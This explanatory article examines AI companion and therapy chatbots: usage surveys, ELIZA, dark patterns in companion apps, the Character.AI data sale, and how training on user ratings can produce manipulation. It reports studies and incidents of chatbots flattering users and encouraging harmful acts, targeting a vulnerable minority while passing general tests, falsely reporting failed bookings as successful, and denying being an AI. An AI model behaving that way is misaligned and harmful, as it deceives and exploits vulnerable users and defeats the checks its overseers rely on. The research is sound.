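# AI companions and therapy chatbots: emotional manipulation, hidden aims and effects on users

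## Companion chatbots, their roles and the interests behind them

An AI companion is a chatbot that someone uses for an ongoing social or emotional relationship, whether or not its maker designed it for that. People talk to these chatbots as they would to a friend, a romantic partner or a therapist. Grohol (2026), in *AI as a Therapist, Companion, and Romantic Partner*, treats these as separate roles because the risks differ, but acknowledges that users move between them. In the mid-1960s, people were already confiding in a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that played a psychotherapist. Today's programs are far more fluent, millions of people talk to them, and the companies that run them need to earn revenue.

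### What people use, and how many do

Companion apps such as Replika, Nomi and Character.AI sell an ongoing relationship with a character the user picks or invents. Prospect's *Your chatbot doesn't love you* (2025) describes them as offering round-the-clock emotional support, extending to romance and sex. Companies promote general assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude mainly for search, writing and work, but users can also confide in them. Clinical chatbots are narrower. Woebot, an early example, delivered exercises from cognitive behavioural therapy, a talking treatment that works on distorted patterns of thought. According to Grohol, clinical products generally have a defined scope, safety protocols and clinical oversight, whereas a general assistant follows the conversation wherever the user takes it.

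Estimates of how many adults use chatbots for company or comfort run from 4% to a third, and much of the spread comes from differences in what pollsters counted. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, surveyed 5,119 US adults for the Pew Research Center in February 2026 and found that about half use chatbots at all. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of adults use them for emotional support or advice and 4% for companionship. The share who get emotional support from chatbots rises to one in five among adults under 30, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). For teenagers, Silberling (2026), in *About 12% of U.S. teens turn to AI for emotional support*, reports a separate Pew finding that 16% use chatbots for casual conversation.

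*The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, gives a much larger American figure, 27% of adult internet users. The centre counted anyone who had used AI in the previous six months for at least one of seven purposes, and the first purpose listed was amusement. Two thirds of this group had used AI to entertain themselves, while only 20% had turned to it when lonely and 9% for romantic chat. That is about 5% of adult internet users who went to a chatbot out of loneliness and between 2% and 3% who went for romance. These shares are close to Pew's 4% for companionship, so the two surveys' results differ far less than their headline figures suggest.

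British figures are higher and hard to reconcile with these. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, includes a census-representative survey of 2,028 people. In the past year, 33% had used AI for emotional purposes, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The question covered social interaction as well as support, and a single conversation was enough to count. *Large Language Models in the UK*, by Enock and Margetts at the Oxford Internet Institute, reports that 31% of regular users of these systems (not of the whole population) use them for personal and emotional support. Emotional dependence means continued reliance on a chatbot for emotional needs despite little benefit or some harm. Worries about it apply far more to the 4% who use AI for emotional purposes daily than to everyone who did so at least once in the year.

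Most people who turn to chatbots for companionship or emotional support seem to use general assistants. Of the companion users whom the Imagining the Digital Future Center surveyed, 83% had used ChatGPT in the past six months and 8% had used Character.AI. That comparison is weaker than it looks, because the question covered use for any purpose and the centre recruited people who used systems like ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Americans report using ChatGPT far more than other chatbots* (2026) also covers use for any purpose, but it surveyed US adults whether or not they used AI. It found that 3% used Character.AI and 44% used ChatGPT. Even if all of that 3% used Character.AI for emotional support, they could not account for the 10% of adults who get such support from a chatbot. Pew's list leaves out Replika and its smaller rivals. Dedicated companion apps also matter more for the young,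 as 7% of adults under 30 use Character.AI (Pew Research Center, 2026). GMX's *A third of Brits use AI for emotional support* reports that 5% in the British survey used bots designed as friends or romantic partners. A study or law that covers only dedicated apps will miss most of the people concerned.

### How a chatbot gets its character

Nearly all of these products use a language model, a neural network that developers train on an enormous body of text to predict what comes next. After this training alone, the model can continue a text in any voice, such as a nurse's or a pirate's, and has no consistent manner of its own.

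Much of a chatbot's manner comes from post-training, the techniques that developers apply after the initial training (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). One common technique is reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare candidate replies and mark the one they prefer, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the developer adjusts the chatbot until its replies score well. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue that this procedure rewards replies that people perceive as warm and empathic. They also trace sycophancy to this procedure. A sycophantic model tends to agree with or flatter the user even when that makes its replies less accurate or its advice worse. Their argument draws on existing research and does not establish how large the effect is in any particular product.

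A company that builds on the model then writes a system prompt, which is a set of instructions that the model receives before the conversation starts and that the user usually never sees. The prompt gives the model a persona, meaning a name, a history and a way of talking. For example, the model might play Maya, a night-shift nurse who teases the user and remembers his exams. The same model can play a clerk who handles refunds if it is given a different prompt. *The Limits of Computation*, an essay on ELIZA and its successors, conjectures that this capacity for personas led OpenAI to launch ChatGPT as a chatbot in 2022, a choice the company has not fully explained.

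Some users also customize their companions. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 28% of companion users had told their bot how to treat them, 19% had named it and 16% had assigned it a gender.

A companion's memory is handled by software separate from the model. The model typically keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so the app saves notes or old messages and adds them to the model's input in later conversations. When a companion asks how an exam went, the app has retrieved a saved line about the exam, but to the user it feels as if the companion had been thinking about them.

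Together, these parts can produce relationship-seeking behaviour, which builds a bond with the user through means such as simulated emotion, disclosures about the character's own life and signs of personal investment in the user. This behaviour encourages anthropomorphism, the habit of attributing human qualities to a machine. Designers who deliberately encourage the habit are also said to anthropomorphise.

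### ELIZA and its first users

Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, found that a very simple program could set the habit off. His program, ELIZA, had no neural network and no training. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in detail how it worked, hoping this would dispel the magic. ELIZA scanned each sentence the user typed for keywords, picked the highest-ranked one and looked for a matching template. One template turned "I am" followed by any words into "How long have you been" followed by the same words, regardless of their meaning. ELIZA replied to "It seems that you hate me" with "What makes you think I hate you". When it found no keyword, it printed a stock remark such as "Please go on" or reused something the user had typed earlier.

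ELIZA's keywords and templates were stored in a script separate from the program, so a different script produced a different conversation. The most famous script, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats clients' statements back to them. The script's role was roughly that of a system prompt in a chatbot today.

Weizenbaum had his program play a psychiatrist for a practical reason. As Weizenbaum (1967) pointed out in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, a psychiatrist is free to pose as someone who knows almost nothing about the world. A patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes that the doctor has a purpose in asking, and the knowledge and insight that purpose would require. Weizenbaum also told newcomers to imagine a problem, pretend that they were talking to a psychiatrist and never step out of that role. When they did step out of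 it, the replies quickly stopped making sense.

ELIZA's best-known user was Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew that it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, typed a few sentences, and then asked him to leave the room. In 1967 Weizenbaum offered the story as a sign of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding. He was already uneasy in his 1966 paper, where he reported that some subjects were very hard to convince that ELIZA was not human and warned that people might credit such a program with judgement as well as understanding. "A certain danger lurks there", he wrote. In his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason*, he made the secretary's story part of a darker argument, writing that short exposure to a simple program could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people" (quoted in the Eliza Archaeology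 project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary*, 2024).

The evidence for that phrase is thin. It consists of anecdotes, and the secretary need not have been deluded to ask for privacy, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. The Eliza Archaeology project has also found that the famous transcript of a "young lady" talking to DOCTOR was edited before publication. In a draft from March 1965 she hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. Later writers have often treated her and the secretary as the same person. The story does support the smaller claim that a person can know she is typing to a machine and still treat it as a confidant, and this is the claim that matters for AI companions. Telling such a person that it is a machine would not change how she treats it.

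Weizenbaum never meant DOCTOR as treatment, and *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he did not intend ELIZA as a chatbot at all. In 1967 he wrote that psychotherapy was not his field, and noted that Kenneth Colby, a practising psychoanalyst, proposed to use conversational programs with real patients. Weizenbaum then expected technical problems to delay the plan for a very long time, but in 1976 he objected on moral grounds, in a passage that Fjeldsted quotes in the manual for his microcomputer version of ELIZA. Weizenbaum had thought it essential that a helper take part in the other person's experience of the problem and come to understand it through empathy. He had not imagined that a psychiatrist would want to replace this with "pure technique". Supporters of clinical chatbots can answer that technique sometimes works, which trials can test. His argument applies more strongly to users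 who wrongly believe that someone is taking part in their experience.

### Role and agenda

DOCTOR played the role of a psychiatrist, but its aims were different. Weizenbaum stated that one of the main ones was to keep the conversation going, even if that meant concealing the program's misunderstandings. He thought this a poor aim, and for a later version he wrote a script that revealed what the program had failed to understand.

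Every AI companion's role can be distinguished from its agenda. The role is what the chatbot presents itself as, such as a friend, partner or therapist. The agenda is the set of aims that shape its replies, whether they come from the company, the training, the written instructions or the model itself. An agenda need not be secret or bad. A company may sincerely want its users to feel less lonely and also want them to renew their subscriptions.

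Human therapists who bill by the session also have a financial reason to prolong treatment, but their duties to the client limit how far they may act on it. Grohol lists continuing risk assessment, legally required reports, safety planning and the capacity to escalate when a patient needs more help. A general chatbot cannot check whether someone has followed a safety plan, and it bears no legal responsibility for its advice. Calling a companion app a friend, or even a therapist, does not by default create any of these duties. The user instead has terms of service, which, as Grohol observes, few people read. Confidentiality is one example of this gap in protection. In the survey by the Imagining the Digital Future Center, 39% of companion users had told AI things they would not tell other people, while only 31% had a lot of trust, or complete trust, that the conversations were private.

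Suppose a woman types that she has told nobody how badly she is coping since her divorce, and the reply on her screen is "I'm glad you told me. Come back tomorrow and tell me more." If a therapist wrote it, she could infer that someone with training thinks another conversation is worthwhile, that her disclosure is confidential within known limits, and that a person will have to act if she writes something alarming tomorrow. If it came from a companion app whose company counts how many users return each day, the same words serve to bring her back, and whatever more she tells the app goes into a commercial record. The sentence may also have appeared without anyone planning it, because raters had liked similar sentences. She may feel better in all of these cases, but the invitation is evidence that coming back would be good for her only if it came from the therapist.

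A user who treats an app's reply as she would a therapist's has a therapeutic misconception, the mistaken belief that a chatbot provides treatment with the skill and duties of a therapist. Users can form such a belief unaided, as ELIZA's users did, but a company can also encourage it. Reframing means changing what a user takes an interaction to be, for example from using a product to caring for a friend. Closing the app can then feel like abandoning someone. A design that exploits this feeling to keep a user there when she intends to leave is a dark pattern, the general term for designs that steer users towards what benefits the company. It may also be emotional manipulation, which uses guilt, fear, attachment or similar feelings to bypass or exploit the user's judgement, though philosophers dispute the exact test.

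Some users already suspect that their chatbot has an agenda. In the same survey, 36% agreed that AI cares about their well-being, and 27% said that their bot at times wants to keep them talking. One respondent wrote that AI is good at making people feel cared for, and added, "That's what it is paid to do." Whether that is true of a given product depends on how its maker earns money, what the training rewarded and what the system prompt contains. Users can see almost none of this in the conversation.

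## Where a chatbot's aims come from: revenue, training and instructions

A chatbot's aims can come from how its company makes money, the ratings used to train it, or the instructions someone wrote for it, and the model could conceivably also develop goals of its own. The evidence is fairly good for revenue and training. It is patchy for written instructions, which outsiders seldom see, and weak for the model's own goals.

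### What the business rewards

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, in-app purchases and advertising, and the conversations they store may also be valuable. These sources of income create different incentives. When subscribers pay a flat fee, every reply adds to the company's computing bill but not to its revenue, so heavy users are less profitable than light ones. The company needs subscribers to renew, which gives it a reason to foster attachment but no particular reason to want long sessions. Advertising pays by the view, so a person who opens twenty chats a day brings in more than one who opens two. In-app currency, which people buy with real money and spend on things like outfits for the character, sells best when users return often.

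In *Playing Games with My Heart*, Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues (2026) examined how five companion apps pursue these aims through their design. From a list of more than 130 apps, they selected those that simulate relationships and let users customise the character, then chose the five with the most users. In November 2025 a researcher followed a script to sign up for each app, create a character, try the free features, buy currency and a subscription, and finally cancel. The researcher also left each app alone for 4 hours and for 25 hours to see what notifications it sent. Two team members independently annotated each app's recordings from after sign-up, then compared notes. They counted a design as a dark pattern if it distorted the choices or information available to users, whether or not the designer intended it to.

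They marked 276 dark patterns in all, and at least 50 in every app.

| App | Dark patterns | Human-like presentation of the character | Stereotypes and erotica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 63 | 51 | 2 |
| Linky | 59 | 18 | 33 |
| HiWaifu | 53 | 19 | 3 |
| Paradot | 51 | 58 | 13 |
| Nomi | 50 | 25 | 4 |

Many of these designs also appear in other apps. The subscribe button is large, while users have to tap a small X to decline. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video ad every time a chat opens. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency for their first visit of the day, and Linky puts this reward on the subscription screen, so users see the offer again whenever they collect it.

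Other designs draw on the user's relationship with the character. Paradot tells users that their character is forming memories, then pitches an upgrade to those who tap to see them. In Replika, the companion's avatar stands in the background of the subscription screen and responds warmly when the user buys things for it, so a purchase may feel like pleasing a friend. Linky, Paradot and Replika track the relationship in levels. Users climb these levels through certain actions in the app and unlock features such as more "intimacy" with the character.

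The annotators disagreed about 23 of the 276, often over when an ordinary sales technique becomes manipulative. An app with more screens also gives them more to mark, so Replika's count of 63 does not show that it is worse than Nomi. The team saw each app only as a new user would. The audit is good evidence that the leading apps of this kind contain designs that serve the company's income at users' expense, and that some of these designs work through the character, but it did not measure how the designs affect users or revenue.

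Companies usually don't disclose the metric behind such designs. Knox, Bradford and colleagues (2025) describe an exception in *Harmful Traits of AI Companions*. The developers of XiaoIce, a companion chatbot with millions of users, explicitly optimised it for engagement.

### What becomes of the conversations

A company can also sell its records of what users told it, along with the rest of the business. This possibility arose when the operator of Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), and set out to sell or license its assets.

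The US Justice Department's bankruptcy office told the court that Character.AI had 12 million monthly users, who typically spent two hours a day on the platform (Smalley, 2026, *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats*). The office also said that when users asked the chatbot whether their conversations were private, it called itself a "safe, confidential space" and promised to share nothing without their permission, although the company's privacy policy allowed it to transfer personal information in a sale of the business. The company had updated that policy on 1 July, when it was already looking for a buyer.

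A therapist character on Character.AI made a similar promise, telling testers from two consumer groups that anything they shared "stays just between you and me" (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*). The character had no control over the records. The company may not have written the promise itself, since a model playing a therapist tends to produce a therapist's assurances because they are common in the text it learned from.

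Forty-two attorneys general asked the court to stop the planned sale of Character.AI users' data. The data included chats in which users had discussed self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts with "therapist" and "physician" characters, according to *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say* (Constantin, 2026). It also included users' IP addresses and the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. The sale would cover more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors, according to *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* (Oregon Department of Justice, 2026).

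The attorneys general objected that the deal would free the buyer from Character.AI's privacy policy and from any duty to delete a user's data on request. But Sydney Saubestre of the Center for Democracy and Technology, whom Smalley interviewed before the company had picked a bidder, expected the old policy to bind a buyer until users agreed to a change. Rijo's *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (2026) explains that the original agreement depended on a court order allowing the chats to be transferred without asking users again. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Logs Sale* (2026) describes a statement by North Carolina's attorney general saying that the court ordered a privacy ombudsman to review any sale of user data.

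On 2 December Character.ai named Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, a firm less than three weeks old, as the winner of its auction (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The firm had bid over $32 million for the brand, the apps, the models and certain other assets. Users' information moves with the platform so that they can keep their characters and chat histories, and the company denies that this amounts to selling data to a data buyer. The terms exclude the accounts and data of users under 18. As of 5 December the court had not yet approved the sale, and a hearing was scheduled for 7 and 8 December.

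Excluding minors answers the most serious objection, but what adults confided still goes to a new owner they did not choose. The $32 million price comes to about $1.70 for each of the roughly 19 million US accounts that do not belong to minors, and it also covers the brand and the models. Bankrupt sellers get poor prices, but this is too little to suggest that the company encouraged people to confide in its characters so that it could later sell the chats. The chats came up for sale because the company had kept them and then ran out of money.

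### How training on ratings can select manipulation

Suppose a company trains its chatbot on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Training makes replies like the popular ones more likely and replies like the unpopular ones less likely. The company then releases the updated model, collects new ratings and repeats the process. This can make the chatbot manipulative even if nobody intends it. If a flattering or guilt-inducing reply comes up by chance and earns a thumbs-up, training reinforces it just as it would reinforce a clear explanation.

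In symbols, training of this kind looks for the policy π, meaning the model's way of choosing replies, that maximises

*J*(π) = E[*r*(*u*, *y*)]

Here *u* is a user, including whatever the model can see about them, *y* is the reply, *r* is the rating that the user gives, and E stands for the average over users and replies. A user's long-term interest calls for a different quantity:

*W*(π) = E[*w*(*u*, *y*)]

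where *w* is how much better or worse off the reply leaves that user months later. A company can collect *r* within seconds, whereas *w* takes months to show and is hard to attribute to one conversation. For most replies the two agree, since people like correct answers and benefit from them. Manipulation becomes profitable where they come apart.

An invented example shows how this can affect a small minority. A chatbot has 1,000 users who are tempted to start drinking again, and 20 of them are unusually dependent on it. It can either discourage all 1,000 from drinking or tell them to go ahead. Among the 980 other users, 80% give a thumbs-up to discouragement and 30% to encouragement. Among the 20 dependent users, 40% give a thumbs-up to discouragement and 90% to encouragement.

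A model that discourages everyone would receive an expected 784 + 8 = 792 thumbs-up, compared with 294 + 18 = 312 for one that encourages everyone. Training therefore favours the responsible reply as long as the model cannot tell the groups apart. On these figures, encouraging everyone would earn more thumbs-up only if more than half of all users were dependent. But a model that can recognise the dependent users may discourage the 980 and encourage the 20, which yields 784 + 18 = 802. This is one percentage point better than the responsible policy, and there would still be a smaller gain with only one dependent user.

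If discouragement adds 1 unit of long-term welfare for any user and encouragement takes 10 from a dependent user, the responsible policy produces 1,000 units in total and the targeted policy produces 980 − 200 = 780. The targeted policy gets a higher average rating but produces 22% less welfare, and the whole loss falls on the 20 dependent users. An inspector who read 100 of these conversations at random would have about a 13% chance of seeing none from those 20 users.

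Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tried this with actual models and simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that had already had safety training and almost always behaved well at first. A second model played the users and rated the replies. Over several rounds, the team trained the chatbot on the best-rated and worst-rated conversations.

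In therapy-like conversations, the simulated users wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rewarded the chatbot for supporting them, which it began to do within a few rounds. In another task, the chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. The user could not see the failure, and the chatbot learned to report that the booking had gone through.

The team then changed the therapy users so that only 2% of them rewarded harmful encouragement. The background descriptions of this 2% implied that they were gullible or over-dependent on the chatbot. The trained model gave these users harmful encouragement and gave the rest appropriate advice. The result held even when no one was described as gullible, as long as something distinguished the two groups.

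Adding standard safety examples did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when they made up 75% of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better. But in the booking task, the chatbot stopped inventing successful bookings and began talking users out of booking, which is harder to detect.

This is strong evidence that the mechanism can operate, but weak evidence about how often it does, because the experiment had no real users and the team designed the ratings to reward harm. Williams and colleagues concede that one of their four settings is unrealistic, but argue that the results matter if even a small share of real people would rate replies this way. The models are long outdated, although the same thing happened with a larger one, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2. Training over conversations of up to ten turns was too unstable to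 show whether the extra length makes manipulation worse.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered to ChatGPT users. OpenAI reported in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. The company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

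OpenAI had some warning, because a few expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But the company's automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy. It gave more weight to the users' reaction than to the testers' concerns and released the update on 24 and 25 April. It rewrote the system prompt that Sunday night to limit the damage and began restoring the old version on Monday. OpenAI's earlier, shorter post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much focus on short-term feedback.

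OpenAI's trial with users failed as a safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new training signal. Both recorded whether people liked the replies (*r* in the notation above), so a model that had become better at getting approval was bound to do well in the trial.

It is uncertain how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, said only that user feedback had "likely" amplified the shift, and did not separate its effect from that of the other changes. The update also made the model more agreeable in general, and OpenAI did not report that it singled out vulnerable people. The episode supports the claim that ratings can push a commercial chatbot towards pleasing its users in ways that harm them, but the evidence that training can make a chatbot single out a small number of vulnerable users still comes from simulation.

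### Instructions and personas

A system prompt can give a chatbot an agenda without any further training. The operator of Maya, the teasing night-shift nurse, could add instructions saying that she is jealous of the user's friends and should bring up the premium plan whenever he sounds lonely. The same model would then discourage his friendships and try to sell him the plan, and he would not see the instructions. New instructions can also take effect quickly. OpenAI says the new system prompt in its emergency repair removed much of the harm before the old model was restored.

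Some companies openly offer jealous characters. Rauh and colleagues found a "Yandere" category in Linky, a label from Japanese fiction for lovers who are possessive, obsessive and sometimes violent. HiWaifu let users adjust how flirtatious characters were, including one it introduced as the user's mother. People who choose a jealous character know roughly what they are getting, which they wouldn't if the operator had added the jealousy without telling them.

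Other documented cases concern limits that companies failed to set. Knox and colleagues cite reporting that Meta's internal rules for its chatbots explicitly allowed "romantic or sensual" interactions with children. They also cite xAI's release of a companion that pushed sexually explicit role-play in the Grok app, while the app's iPhone version was reportedly rated for users as young as 12. In these cases companies decided how far a character could go, but there is no sign in them of a company instructing a companion to make its user jealous or to sell. The argument that commercial personas have hidden sales goals therefore rests mostly on how easily an operator could write them.

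Such instructions are hard to find by reading a chatbot's replies. Rauh and colleagues recorded 171 instances of human-like presentation, such as characters saying they were hungry or suggesting going out for coffee. They traced 67 to the app's interface and 84 to text or images from the model, and could not determine the source of the other 20. Even for the 84, an outsider cannot tell whether the behaviour came from training or from a prompt. The user feels the same pull either way, but the source affects how hard the behaviour is to fix. A company can quickly delete a line from a prompt, but may have to retrain the model to remove behaviour that came from training.

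### Goals of the model's own

A model might also pursue a goal that no company, rater or prompt writer asked for. Manipulative replies alone are not enough to establish this, since training on ratings can produce them in a system with no goals. Williams and colleagues looked for further evidence in the model's reasoning. They took a model trained on therapy conversations in which 10% of users were exploitable and gave it a private scratchpad to use before replying. They then showed it two versions of the same person, one with the traits of an exploitable user and one without.

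The scratchpad text differed between the two. When the model was about to encourage something harmful, it nearly always justified this by the user's well-being, sometimes after misreading the facts of the case. The text quite often endorsed deceiving users for their own good, but it rarely stated a harmful aim outright. When the researchers confronted the model about its tailored treatment, it tended either to refuse to continue or to "admit" what it was doing.

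The model gave different advice to different people and wrote justifications for it in its scratchpad. Williams and colleagues do not conclude that this shows intent, because earlier research had shown that a model's written reasoning may not reflect the process that produces its reply. They had not used the scratchpad in training, and they suggest that the model may have absorbed the excuses it gave to users and repeated them there. It remains unclear whether anything in the model amounted to a wish to manipulate users.

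OpenAI acknowledged in May 2025 that it was researching emotional reliance but had not yet included it in its pre-release checks. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat personality problems as grounds for blocking a launch.

General tests may miss behaviour that targets particular users. Williams and colleagues ran their manipulative models through public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, and often found no change from the original model. When only 2% of users were exploitable, they found no difference at all. A model can therefore score well on average in such tests and still seriously harm a few people.

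### Harmful traits and the case for restraint

Revenue and training are two entries on a longer list. Knox and colleagues propose eight causes of harmful traits in AI companions:

- the digital nature of the companion
- training data that expresses the trait
- misaligned training objectives, such as engagement
- commercial incentives
- short product-design cycles
- the lack of established norms for relationships with AI
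- design for believability, so that users suspend their disbelief about the companion's feelings
- design that serves what users want now over what they want for themselves, like handing a cigarette to someone who is trying to quit

The traits Knox and colleagues study most closely are the absence of a natural end to the relationship, vulnerability to the company's closing the product, high attachment anxiety, and a tendency to make users feel protective. Several of these can arise without any agenda. The relationship has no natural end, for example, because software does not age or move away. One Replika user, in a post they quote, knew that the companion was a program and still worried about what would become of it if the conversations stopped. A company that depends on subscription renewals has little reason to relieve that worry. As an alternative, Knox and colleagues point to some Tamagotchis,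 virtual pets of the 1990s, which grew up, found a partner and left, giving their owners a happy ending.

These connections are all hypotheses for others to test, and the traits come from science fiction as well as real incidents and expert discussion. The framework helps identify what to measure and where a designer might intervene, but it does not show how common or strong the effects are. It also helps explain a conflict in the Character.AI sale. Closing the service would have kept adults' chats from a new owner, but it would also have taken away characters people had become attached to.

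Commercial incentives can also favour restraint. Users may leave a company they believe exploits lonely people, and families may sue it. Smalley reports that at least seven families had sued Character.AI over suicides or other harm to mental health, and that the lawsuits hastened its financial decline. OpenAI withdrew its update within days, even though users in its trial had liked it. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* reports that Character.AI ended open-ended chats for users under 18 in 2025, a step the company called in many respects "more conservative than our peers".

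That step was part of a safety effort at a company under growing scrutiny from parents and lawmakers, so it is better evidence for the effect of public pressure than for that of competition. Companion apps have had plenty of competition. Rauh and colleagues cite a count of 16 active apps in 2022 and 337 by July 2025, yet all five popular apps they audited still had dozens of dark patterns.

Their study of customer reviews suggests one reason. For each app and each type of problem, they retrieved the 20 Google Play reviews that best matched a description of the problem. On average, about 14 of the 20 reviews retrieved for technical faults, such as crashes and poor memory, did complain of them, compared with about 6 of 20 for each of the two main kinds of dark pattern. Some of that gap arises because the descriptions used terms that customers don't, such as "choice architecture". But customers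 also can't complain about what they don't notice. GPT-4o's flattery reached many users at once, and OpenAI could see the problem within a weekend. But a chatbot that manipulated 2% of its users and treated the others well would give most reviewers no reason to complain.

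## Hidden conversational goals and how users react to learning of them

For *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) built a companion chatbot called "Day". After 22 adults had each talked with Day for about a month, the researchers let them read the instructions behind its replies. The participants had known from the start that Day was a chatbot that imitated a person, but not that a written plan for each of them guided its side of the conversation.

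### How Day worked

Two language models ran Day. When a participant opened a new chat, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro first read everything that the participant and Day had written to each other, which took 30 to 40 seconds. It then wrote a plan with four parts:

- a psychological profile of the participant, two or three paragraphs long
- a list of "insights", each of which paired a habit of the participant's with a tactic for responding to it
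- some shared memories, with advice on how to bring them up
- three or four goals for the conversation

A second model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, wrote Day's replies. With every message, it received the plan and a standing system prompt telling it to be the best friend the user had ever had. The researchers used two models because Gemini could process a whole chat history at once and Claude answered quickly enough for a natural conversation.

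Day's plans for its chats were intimate. One profile described a participant's "deep-seated guilt", and the goals for the next chat included finding out what caused that guilt and how it affected the participant's relationships. Another participant drank coffee every day although she disliked it, and called it her "liquid responsibility". Day's goals for her included exploring the ritual's "emotional and philosophical significance".

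Gemini wrote each plan under one of two strategies. The vertical, or depth-seeking, strategy was to explore a few topics thoroughly and look for the person's motives, fears and values. Under this strategy, Day kept returning to one woman's thesis until she typed "btw let's change topic!" The horizontal, or topic-switching, strategy was to look for parts of the person's life that had not yet come up. Under this one, Day told a man who had been talking about his video games that it was "getting a bit tired talking about games". The researchers switched Day from vertical to horizontal on 22 July 2025 and back again on 22 August, so 18 of the 22 participants talked with both versions.

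### Before and after the reveal

The study required 40 minutes of chat, but participants averaged 3.4 hours. Each participant then went through the transcript with a researcher, read extracts from other people's chats with Day, and finally saw Day's plan for them.

Eleven of the 22 said Day had sometimes felt as if it "had its own agenda", largely because of how it asked questions. One woman felt pushed and wanted time to relax, and another said she had just been following along. Four people liked Day's initiative, including a man who found Day much better than people at asking follow-up questions. Twelve acted on its suggestions, and one went to a bookshop with his girlfriend because Day had proposed it.

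People could sense that Day was steering them and still misjudge why. When one man tried to end a topic, Day answered, "Come on, that's it? I'm invested now". He remembered this as one of the first times Day seemed different from an ordinary tool. But the system prompt instructed Day to meet flat answers with some variation of "C'mon, that's it? Gimme something more." Another participant said that Day had "a mind of its own" because it changed the subject when she was venting. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) offers a possible explanation, which is that a system that switches roles on its own may lead people to see it as more autonomous.

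Yun and colleagues report that all 22 participants saw their conversations differently after the reveal. One had "no clue" beforehand that Day had goals. The woman who had felt pushed now thought Day was "the mastermind of our conversation". One man was pleased because the planning had saved him from "talking to a wet blanket". Eleven participants reconsidered moments when Day had seemed to learn from them. One had believed that Day had noticed their reluctance to go deeper, but now realised that horizontal Day never went deep with anyone. Three laughed at themselves for having changed their behaviour to try to influence Day.

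Some people did not care, or preferred not to know. An accounting consultant said the plan didn't matter at all, since nobody needs to understand a vacuum cleaner to use one. Her answer is hard to reconcile with the figure of 22 out of 22, which probably includes people whose views changed very little. The man who was glad of the planning would still have preferred not to know about it, because he feared he would keep looking for "hooks" in whatever Day wrote.

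Even after seeing the plan, participants kept saying that Day "wanted depth" or had "decided to move on", and 16 still credited it with adapting to them. One man said Day's replies had made him feel heard, then said Day had never cared about him. This did not make him sad, because he had not been especially vulnerable with it. Twelve people wanted controls, such as a way to stop Day from probing when they were tired.

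These reactions might differ among other people or in other settings. The participants were 24 years old on average, mostly well educated, and recruited through personal contacts (snowball sampling). They knew that other people might read their chats, and the researchers had asked them to talk as they would in a coffee shop. No control group reread its chats without seeing a plan, so some of the second thoughts may have come from the rereading. Participants also saw their profiles and Day's goals together, and the profile alone could have unsettled some of them.

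The study's biggest limitation is that researchers set the goals and had nothing to sell. Day's plans were mostly about getting to know people. A participant who learned that Day had brought up her loneliness to sell her a subscription would probably have been angrier, and with better reason. The study is good evidence that people differ in how much they want to know about a chatbot's goals, but it can't be used to predict how they would react to commercial goals.

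### Denying being an AI

Early in one participant's chats, the chatbot Day mentioned that it had just eaten leftover pizza. She asked how it could eat pizza if it was an AI. Day replied, "I'm not AI, I'm just Day", and asked whether she was feeling okay. Its system prompt instructed it never to identify itself as any kind of AI and described it as having a body and being able to eat, sleep and feel pain.

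The participant seems not to have believed it, since she later asked Day whether it went offline when a user was inactive. For people like her, who had agreed to talk to a chatbot, the pretence mostly damaged Day's credibility. Five participants objected when Day described physical acts such as making coffee. One of them said a story about having lunch should have made her feel more immersed but "had the opposite effect". Yun and colleagues argue that designers should not try to fool users into thinking an AI is human, and they explained the human framing to all participants at the end.

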